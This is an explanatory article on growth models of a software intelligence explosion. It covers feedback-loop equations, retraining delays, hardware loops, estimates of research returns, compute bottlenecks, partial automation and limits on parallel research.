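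In another respect the example is cautious, because it starts from today's pace of software progress, although full automation could add millions of AI researchers and speed up that progress immediately. If the first doubling took one month, as Eth and Davidson suppose, all nine doublings would take less than four months. But the tenfold speedup applies only to software. If software and growing compute contribute equally to progress today, and compute keeps growing as before, overall progress would be about 5.5 times as fast as it is now.

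### A larger workforce or a better one

The equation treats software quality as a single number, A, but an improvement can make AI researchers need less compute to run or make them better at research. If A measures inference efficiency, the workforce grows in proportion to it, as the equation assumes. Nine doublings would turn 20 million AI researchers into about 10 billion with the same intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls this a "labour explosion". Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

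Chan and colleagues' example uses training efficiency instead. When training becomes more efficient, a company can train a more capable model on the same chips. To use the equation, they have to assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Eth and Davidson deal with this by counting an improvement in capability as a doubling of software if it increases AI's research output as much as doubling efficiency would. This makes research labour proportional to A by definition, but such doublings are hard to measure before AI does the research.

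The example's result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose all progress comes from matching a model's performance with a smaller model. A model half the size takes half as much compute to run and a quarter as much to train, because by the usual rule for language models it also needs half as much text. Doubling training efficiency would then enlarge the workforce by a factor of only √2. Replacing A with √A in the labour term has the same effect as halving λ, which turns the accelerating case in the table into the fizzle beside it.

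Eth and Davidson consider this possibility but expect training and running costs to fall at similar rates, because some techniques reduce only the cost of running a model. OpenAI found that in image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15 months. The equation could also err in the other direction. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one, a gain in capability is worth more than the extra copies the equation counts.

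Even an infinite A wouldn't necessarily mean unlimited intelligence. Ord gives the example of measuring how long an AI system works, on average, before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable on a given date, this measure goes to infinity, while the share of correct answers only reaches 100%. Similarly, a system with an infinite METR time horizon would always succeed at the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it could still be worse than people at something the tests leave out, such as learning from few examples.

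### Why real loops come in steps

In the continuous equation, every discovery makes the researchers more productive at once. A real feedback loop works in steps. AI researchers find improvements, a company builds them into a new system, and only then does the new system start work. Ord's correction is to model these steps directly. If A_n is software quality after n trips around the loop, and f(A_n) is the gain from the next trip, then

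A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Suppose A starts at 1 and the gain equals the square of A. In the continuous version, where dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite after one year. If each trip takes a year, A is only 2 by then. It then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million after five years. A eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite on every date. It would stay finite however fast f grew, because only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. Capability therefore can't become infinite at a finite date if the generation time is fixed or has a minimum above zero.

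Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time, but only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows very slowly, reaching about five years after a hundred generations and about 14 after a million, but it has no upper limit, so infinitely many generations would take forever. If the nth generation takes 1/2ⁿ years instead, the total time, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, is exactly 1, so infinitely many generations fit into one year.

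Ord proves that in any loop of this kind, A rises to infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. The gains don't have to grow, and can even shrink as 1/n, because the sum of 1/n is still infinite. But if the generation times shrink too slowly to have a finite total, A can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gains are.

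Two of his examples show how sharp the boundary is. In one, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes a number with 620 digits in about two years, but it never becomes infinite. In the other, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Here A reaches infinity after about 100 years, but halfway there it has gained only about 69. Whether growth reaches infinity is therefore a poor guide to how dramatic it would be. Whether a burst fits years of progress into months depends on how short the generation time gets and how much each trip adds.

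Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that each trip multiplies A by a fixed factor. An explosion would then have several phases. Progress begins at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, A levels off as it approaches some upper limit.

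This also makes an explosion harder to recognise from measurements. If AI capabilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but it wouldn't necessarily be heading for infinity. Ord counts returns above 1 over some period as limited evidence for an explosion, because the returns could fall later and the generation time might stop shrinking. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

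### Three-month training runs

Training a new frontier model can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling of software takes less than three months, and by the ninth, software doubles about six times during a three-month training run. At that pace, the methods used to train a model would be far out of date by the time it was finished.

Growth in this example would be much slower if the AI workforce were updated only once every three months, each time with every improvement found so far. With the same λ, β and starting pace, software would be about 18 times as good after 18 months, compared with more than 500 times as good when improvements arrive continuously. The pace would reach ten times its starting value after roughly three years instead of 17 months, and would continue to rise. Even these figures overstate the speed, because a model in training can't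 use methods that researchers discover after the run begins.

Companies could use some of their software gains to shorten training runs. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, estimates that for the pace of progress to double, software has to double about five times without retraining and six times with it. The first five doublings make the AI systems good enough to find improvements twice as fast. The company uses the sixth to train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half the time if the work can be spread over all its chips. By the same reasoning, the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' example would become about two years.

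The delay is longer if full automation arrives suddenly, before training runs have become shorter. Forethought tested this with a simple simulation that starts when software progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Half of the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to retraining. The table shows how many months pass before software quality becomes infinite in the simulation, which represents the end of the explosion.

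| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Forethought concludes that with training runs of about three months, an explosion would probably take more than ten months. The estimate is rough, and it is optimistic about retraining because the simulation assumes that training is continuous and builds on earlier training, so no model has to start from scratch. Without continuous training, each new model would have to finish training before it could help. Ord's theorem would then apply, and the simulation could reach its infinite end point only if training times shrank towards zero.

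Eth and Davidson show how that could happen in principle. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, all the runs together take at most 20 months, however many there are. At 75%, they take at most eight months. A thirtyfold gain in efficiency, for instance, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it, although they allow that shortening every run might use up so much of the software gains that progress stops accelerating.

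The length of a training run is partly a commercial choice, because a company can wait longer for a better model or get a weaker one sooner. If progress were very fast, a model that took three months to train would soon be obsolete, so companies would have a strong reason to choose shorter runs.

They could also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Further training of an existing model takes much less time, and changes to its instructions, its tools or the software that runs it take effect almost immediately. Some of these techniques have improved performance in particular areas as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. But they change only part of the system, and Ord expects these short improvement loops to run out of gains quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

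### The slower route through hardware

If software alone can't keep progress accelerating, better chips and more of them still might. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two further feedback loops. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and the chip manufacturer TSMC, and the resulting chips run more and better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also build and operate the factories and produce the materials for them.

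These loops have longer delays than a training run, which takes roughly three months. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to make as many chips as already exist. New factories take years to build. AI might shorten these delays by improving manufacturing, but physical construction probably has a much longer minimum delay than software does.

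The returns to research look better for chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), by the same three authors, puts r for chip technology at about 5 when all research inputs count. Adjusting for the share of thinking in those inputs, the extra value of more capable models and the fall in r as the easiest improvements run out brings the estimate to about 4. They lower it further because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, but they still expect r to be comfortably above 1. The semiconductor figures that Thorstad uses to argue against the intelligence explosion show about 21 doublings of chip density for about four doublings of research effort, which agrees with the unadjusted estimate.

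For chip production, Davidson and colleagues argue that r should be at least 1 because doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, and above 1 if the robots also improve their own technology. Scarce raw materials could reduce r.

When several loops run together, their r values add up, because AI research labour is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If doubling research effort in both areas produced 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of compute, AI research labour would double 1.3 times. Progress would accelerate even though neither loop could sustain acceleration alone. It would accelerate more slowly than with a software loop whose r was 1.3, because part of each gain would come only after new chips were made.

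Davidson and colleagues guess that software alone has about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration, software and chip technology together about 75%, and all three loops about 90%. These figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They also cover only whether progress would accelerate, not how soon, and a combination that included new factories could take many years to do so.

Every loop eventually runs out of possible improvements, and r then falls below 1. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could still improve by a factor of about 10¹³ before reaching physical limits, and chip technology by about 10⁶. These figures are speculative, but Chan and colleagues' nine doublings require only a factor of about 500.

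Eth and Davidson offer a more cautious comparison, with the human brain. A common estimate is that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁴ over the 30 years or so that a person takes to become a productive adult. The largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10²⁶ operations. If the brain estimate is about right, just matching human learning would have made training about a hundred times more efficient, enough for six or seven of the nine doublings. Eth and Davidson expect the first systems that fully automate AI research to use much more training compute, which would leave room for more doublings.

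## Estimates of research returns from past progress

Whether progress accelerates in these growth models depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Nobody can observe r under full automation yet, so economists estimate it from past progress by comparing how fast research input and output grew. If cumulative effort in a field doubled four times while the quality of its products doubled six times, r was about 1.5.

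Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this kind in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that keeping progress at a constant rate took more and more research in fields as different as computer chips, agriculture and drug development. This means that β, the exponent for how fast ideas get harder to find, is above zero. People often cite the finding against an intelligence explosion, but r falls below 1 only if β is larger than λ, the exponent for how much extra researchers help. Chip research, for example, became much less productive, yet its r was about 5.

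That figure doesn't settle the question for AI software, because Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. In a software intelligence explosion only the labour grows, and Chan and colleagues point out that this makes r lower than if every input grew together.

### Three fields of AI research

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision (interpreting images), reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and language models. They took output from published estimates of how fast software had improved in each field, and measured input by counting the papers published each year that are listed in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. But Chan and colleagues describe this input as the number of distinct authors. Both counts stand in for the amount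 of research labour, which nobody recorded.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.727 to 2.094 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.380 to 2.708 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.069 to 3.212 |

All three central estimates are above 1, which is why progress accelerates in Chan and colleagues' example. But two of the three intervals extend well below 1, and the lower end of the third is only just above it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) lists a lower estimate for computer chess, 0.83, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.12. The data on output are much better for chess because Elo ratings record how good the programs were in each year. For the three AI fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement and had to assume that it was constant.

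Counting papers also misses ideas that come from other fields. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses shortcuts between layers that researchers had developed for computer vision. Leaving out such work doesn't bias the estimate of r if it grew as fast as the work Ho and Whitfill counted. They think academic research probably grew more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, an input measure that covers only the companies overstates the growth in effort, and the true r is higher than the estimate.

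The estimates of λ are harder to believe than those of r. They average 1.40, while many models, including Tadepalli's, don't allow λ to exceed 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make each one about 32% more productive. That might happen in a tiny field where newcomers bring missing skills, but it isn't credible for millions of copies of one AI system, which would all have the same skills and often the same ideas.

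Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and blame the lack of data. They have only one average growth rate per field, so they can estimate r, the ratio of λ to β, much better than either exponent alone, because halving both exponents leaves r unchanged. They hope their estimates of r are still reasonably accurate. Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months uses the separate values of λ and β, so it deserves less trust than their r of 1.39.

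### How fast training efficiency improves

The growth in output is uncertain too. Researchers usually measure it as training efficiency, meaning how much less compute a developer needs each year to train a model of a given ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates that range from threefold to twentyfold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues produced one of the lowest in 2024, from language models released between 2012 and 2023, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found the same rate in 2025. Scher's 2025 estimate is among the highest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives several figures in between, and Chan and colleagues took their doubling time of 4.5 months from it.

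| Estimate | Yearly gain | Doubling time | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | about 8 months | 1.5- to 64-fold |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | about 8 months | 2- to 40-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, main method | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2- to 50-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2- to 400-fold |
| Scher, overall guess | 20-fold | 2.8 months | 2- to 200-fold |

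Estimates disagree partly because researchers use different methods. Some pick a level of ability and look for models that reached it with less and less compute. Few models are at any one level, so a single pair can distort the result. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, or 240 million-fold in a year if it continued. Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho and colleagues did this, but they wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than they estimated.

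The estimates also cover different kinds of progress. Most leave out much of the gain from post-training, because companies publish so little about the compute they use for it. Some include models that learned from a larger model's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with only 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. A company can use this method to come close to its best model with less compute, but not to get a better one.

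In its overview, Epoch AI guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The rate affects r, which is proportional to the number of doublings in output. The language-model estimate of r, 1.89, was based on threefold progress a year. Tenfold progress contains about 2.1 times as many doublings, so with the same research input r would be about 4. But the faster rate may apply only to recent years, when companies began to invest heavily in post-training, while the paper counts used to measure research input go back further. Tadepalli finds that uncertainty about efficiency affects his model's outcome more than all its other inputs combined.

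### Gains that appear only at large scale

A deeper problem is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers. The training compute of notable AI models rose about fourfold a year, and some of the progress these estimates credit to research may be due to the extra compute. If so, r would be lower in a software intelligence explosion, where hardware is fixed, than it was in the past.

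Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the discoveries behind the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which Ho and colleagues had put at 22,000-fold. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its parts one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern network should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even with published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better training data, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at this small scale.

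Gundlach and colleagues found much of the rest by training networks of different sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute that an LSTM needed to reach an easy level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the amount of compute that notable models typically used in 2023, they estimated that the switch to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text (Chinchilla scaling) reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes together by a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two changes whose benefits depend on size account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

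These gains grow with compute even if nobody discovers anything new. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of improved Transformer every year with ever more compute. Its models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but is always twice that of a plain Transformer, which means no progress against that baseline. Using LSTMs as the baseline would therefore show rapid software progress, which would stop as soon as the company's compute stopped growing.

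Counting only the 2.6-fold gain as real research progress would understate r, cutting it to about an eighth of its estimated value, far below 1. A company with fixed hardware that discovered something as good as the Transformer would still get the full benefit immediately at its existing scale. It would lose only the further growth in the benefits of old discoveries.

New ideas might also be harder to recognise. An idea that works well at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has also described many ideas that looked good at small scale but failed at large scale. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

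The evidence for this comes from very small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' largest network had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI criticises them for extrapolating their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. It adds that models recently kept improving during a year when training compute grew little. Better data would explain that more easily than scale-dependent gains would.

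### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate that takes this into account, using OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while they assumed that software improved threefold. On a natural logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, and labour the remaining third:

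r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is just below 1 even though both inputs were growing. Labour has a weight of one-third, so if only labour can grow, r has to be divided by three, which gives 0.32. The same correction lowers the three central estimates from paper counts to between 0.4 and 0.63. Tenfold software progress would raise the corrected figure for language models to about 1.3, but the one for OpenAI to only about 0.67. Whether the corrected r is above 1 therefore depends on which rough measure of research input one uses.

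Dividing by three also makes an assumption about how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, cost-minimising companies will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits total research effort. Ho and Whitfill's correction assumes that σ is exactly 1, so extra labour always helps, but doubling it raises total research effort by only about 26%.

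A common formula shows how low the limit is when σ is below 1. If compute K and labour L start out equally important, research effort F is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose K stays at 1 and L grows without limit. If σ is 0.5, F can at most double. If σ is 0.83, so that ρ is −0.2, F can rise at most 32-fold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the second case and finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster, though that would still fit 30 years of progress into one.

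In the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's essay, a reader objected that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has already changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. The author found this a persuasive argument against a low σ, but thought it was weaker if the scarce input is large experiments rather than compute in general.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested both possibilities in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so they could estimate σ from how strongly the companies shifted towards compute. With all research compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that companies used about 28% more compute per researcher when wages rose 10% relative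 to the price of compute. If labour can replace compute this easily, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that a company could run. If a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion with fixed hardware would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because even a constant number of human researchers could then cause an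 explosion.

More efficient software doesn't remove this limit, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs by the same proportion. A company could still run more experiments per training run by choosing smaller training runs, but its models would be weaker.

One statistical result favors the version with frontier experiments. If total research compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it completely. However, the data for this version are worse. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant. If it changed, they warn, the estimate could be badly wrong, because their assumption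 makes the number of frontier experiments constant. The ratio is doubtful even for 2024, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used far more compute than its final training runs.

The disagreement depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Researchers already predict how large models will perform from much smaller ones. If tests at a thousandth of frontier size are good enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-sized test. This makes research faster, but in Whitfill and Wu's model a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether an explosion happens. For that to change, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. It would also help to predict results without running the experiment, which language models can already do to a modest extent.

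Small tests have misled the whole field before. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for how much training text a model of a given size should have. The rule set too low an amount for large models, partly because they had worked it out on small ones. Chinchilla scaling corrected the mistake two years later.

### Replacing history with experiments

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing historical data, and propose experiments instead. One would measure how much software progress comes from better data and how much from better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026) have since run such a test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined training recipes, ranging from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo-2, with datasets from different years. The oldest dataset, from 2019, had about nine billion tokens from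 web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest, from 2025, are far larger, and their makers trained programs to select the text that improves models most. On what Patel and Han call a naive interpretation, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data, and much less came from work on models.

If most progress comes from data, a software intelligence explosion could be less likely, since more AI researchers don't automatically produce more good data. But Ho and Whitfill note that AI systems can filter data, check it and create new practice problems. If AI systems can do this well enough, progress could still accelerate.

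Another proposal is to test how well improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues have begun to do this at very small scales, but only a few companies have enough compute to do it at frontier scale.

The most direct experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software. Compute would then vary independently of labour, whereas the two rose together in the historical data. Epoch AI's more recent overview still lists research under tight compute limits as worth studying. AI agents would be convenient subjects because a company can run identical copies with different budgets, although people or better agents might achieve more with a small budget.

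AI companies could also publish data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI systems. For now, they have to combine public benchmarks with engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up. In their model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared and that it has been rising, but the 9% figure is only as reliable as the engineers' reports.

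## Growth models with tasks AI cannot do and limits on parallel work

AI can speed up research long before it can do every research task, and some tasks may stay with people for years. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Models of full automation set the share at 100%, so human work can't be a bottleneck. They also assume that any number of AI researchers can usefully work at the same time. In 2026 several economists built models that drop one of these assumptions.

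### When people still do some of the tasks

In the standard growth equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He instead divides research into many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. There are L human researchers, and the AI systems do as much work as X researchers would, where X is the fixed stock of compute multiplied by efficiency.

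The tasks are complements, so a surplus of work on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far it does, this time between tasks. If the developer divides people and compute among the tasks in the best way, total research R is

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This holds as long as there is at least as much AI work for each automated task as human work for each remaining one. Otherwise people help with the automated tasks too, and R is simply L + X. When σ is 0.5, the formula shortens to

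R = 1 / (α²/X + (1−α)²/L)

The table applies it to a company with 100 human researchers.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI work, in researchers | Total research, in researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 962 |
| 80% | 10,000 | 2,155 |
| 80% | unlimited | 2,500 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 10,100 |

With 80% of the tasks automated, even unlimited efficiency raises total research only from 962 to 2,500, because a hundred people still have to do the remaining 20%. Raising the automated share to 99% without improving efficiency helps even less, because the same compute is spread over more tasks. Combining the 99% share with a tenfold gain in efficiency raises research more than tenfold.

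Human work limits research output to L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), where L is human labor, α is the share of tasks AI does, and σ measures how easily some tasks can substitute for others. If AI does 80% of the tasks, research can rise at most 5-fold when σ is 0 (the limit Amdahl's law gives), 25-fold when it is 0.5, and 62-fold when it is 0.61. Nobody has measured σ for the tasks of AI research, so Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation and the economy.

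### Two conditions for acceleration

AI progress raises both efficiency and the share of tasks AI can do. Tadepalli assumes that as the level of AI technology, A, rises, the share left to people falls in proportion to A^(−μ), and the work AI can do on fixed compute rises in proportion to A^η. As in the standard equation, the growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ/A^β, where λ measures the returns to more research at once and β how fast ideas get harder to find. In the long run, R grows like A^η or like A^(μ/(1−σ)), whichever is slower. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if two numbers are both above 1:

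efficiency returns: r_E = λη/β

capability returns: r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

If capability returns are too low, the tasks left to people increasingly slow down the rest. If efficiency returns are too low, the AI workforce grows too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of research. People always keep some tasks in this model, so acceleration doesn't require full automation, only that the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough.

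Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns, r_E, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and staff 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 in natural log units, so r_E is 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that is longer. He also assumes that task lengths above four hours follow a Pareto distribution, in which every doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. With his central estimate of the distribution's exponent, 1.31, the fraction is 60%. He takes horizons to be growing at 1.93 a year on the logarithmic scale (a doubling every 131 days) and credits 46% of that growth to software, the rest to training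 compute:

r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

His unrounded figure is 3.45. To see how much the uncertainty in the inputs matters, he drew 200,000 random combinations of them.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

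Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the exact growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs would remove 24%. The share of draws that led to self-sustaining acceleration rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

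His figure for efficiency growth is the average of four estimates, which range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest counts only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. Using Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year for training efficiency would raise the estimate of efficiency returns to about 2.7.

The capability estimate may be less certain than its interval suggests. Only 15 of the tasks Tadepalli used took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, so the best public models' horizon of 27 hours is already outside his data. METR also assembled the tasks to test AI systems, so their lengths may not match those of real research tasks. When Tadepalli fitted the distribution only to tasks of one hour or more, he found that each doubling of the horizon automated only 30% of the remaining work. He got exponents of 1.34 and 1.87 from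 other data, but those data covered general office work and programming jobs chosen to be short.

### How fast the acceleration would be

Tadepalli counts any self-sustaining acceleration as a software intelligence explosion, however gentle. In his model, each doubling of cumulative research eventually multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), where r is the smaller of the two returns. If r is 1.07, each doubling raises the growth rate by only 5%. With that r, if efficiency starts out growing 2.5-fold a year and no researchers duplicate each other's work, the growth rate would take about 15 years to rise tenfold. By then AI would be about 10¹⁵ times as efficient as at the start, which is more than the 10¹³-fold improvement in software that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think is physically possible.

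The same speedup would take less than two years with returns of 2.21, the top of Tadepalli's 95% interval for the smaller of the two. So years of progress would be compressed into months in fewer than 49% of his draws, unless a sudden jump in the AI workforce made progress fast from the start.

The only compute in the model is the inference compute that runs the AI researchers. Tadepalli leaves out training compute and experiment compute, though he calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The model also counts an AI system that becomes better than any person at choosing research directions only as more efficient at that task. Its choices might change the whole course of the research, which could make an explosion more likely.

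### A robot factory and its engineers

Even if AI could do every task, millions of AI researchers might get in each other's way. Doubling a factory's workers and machines can double its output, but doubling the number of research teams may not double the number of discoveries, because two teams can make the same one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that growth models have overlooked limits on how much research people or AI systems can do at the same time.

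He imagines a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. Its engineers have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds, so no number of engineers with today's tools could finish in ten minutes. The standard equation has no such limit. Suppose the present staff would need a year, and λ is a half, so that doubling the pace takes four times as many people. Finishing in ten minutes would mean working about 53,000 times as fast, and the equation implies that 2.8 billion times as many engineers could do it.

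Better tools raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If the factory had an accurate simulator of its production line, for example, engineers could test many changes at the same time. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, a term that also covers software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, useful research effort is the number of available researchers or the number that can work productively with current tools, whichever is smaller.

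AI research has at least two limits on parallel work. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but can shorten each run only so far. This is one reason Ord's generation time may have a minimum. AI researchers also have to make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. They can't avoid this coordination by trying everything at once. A model with 10 trillion weights, each either 0 or 1, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and storing them all with today's technology would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

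Trammell distinguishes three cases by how quickly the tools improve. Suppose that each doubling of software quality doubles the number of AI researchers and takes 1.5 times as much work as the previous doubling. Suppose also that there are already more AI researchers than the tools can support.

- If the tools can use twice as many researchers after each doubling, the next doubling takes three-quarters as long, as in the standard model.
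- If they can use 1.6 times as many, the next doubling takes about 94% as long. Progress still accelerates, but if the first doubling takes a year, speed becomes infinite after 16 years instead of four.
- If they can use exactly 1.5 times as many, every doubling takes the same time and growth is steady.

This model also has no explosion if r is below 1. But an r above 1 no longer guarantees one, because r was estimated from a past in which Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the main limit. Those data contain little information about how fast the tools for parallel work can improve.

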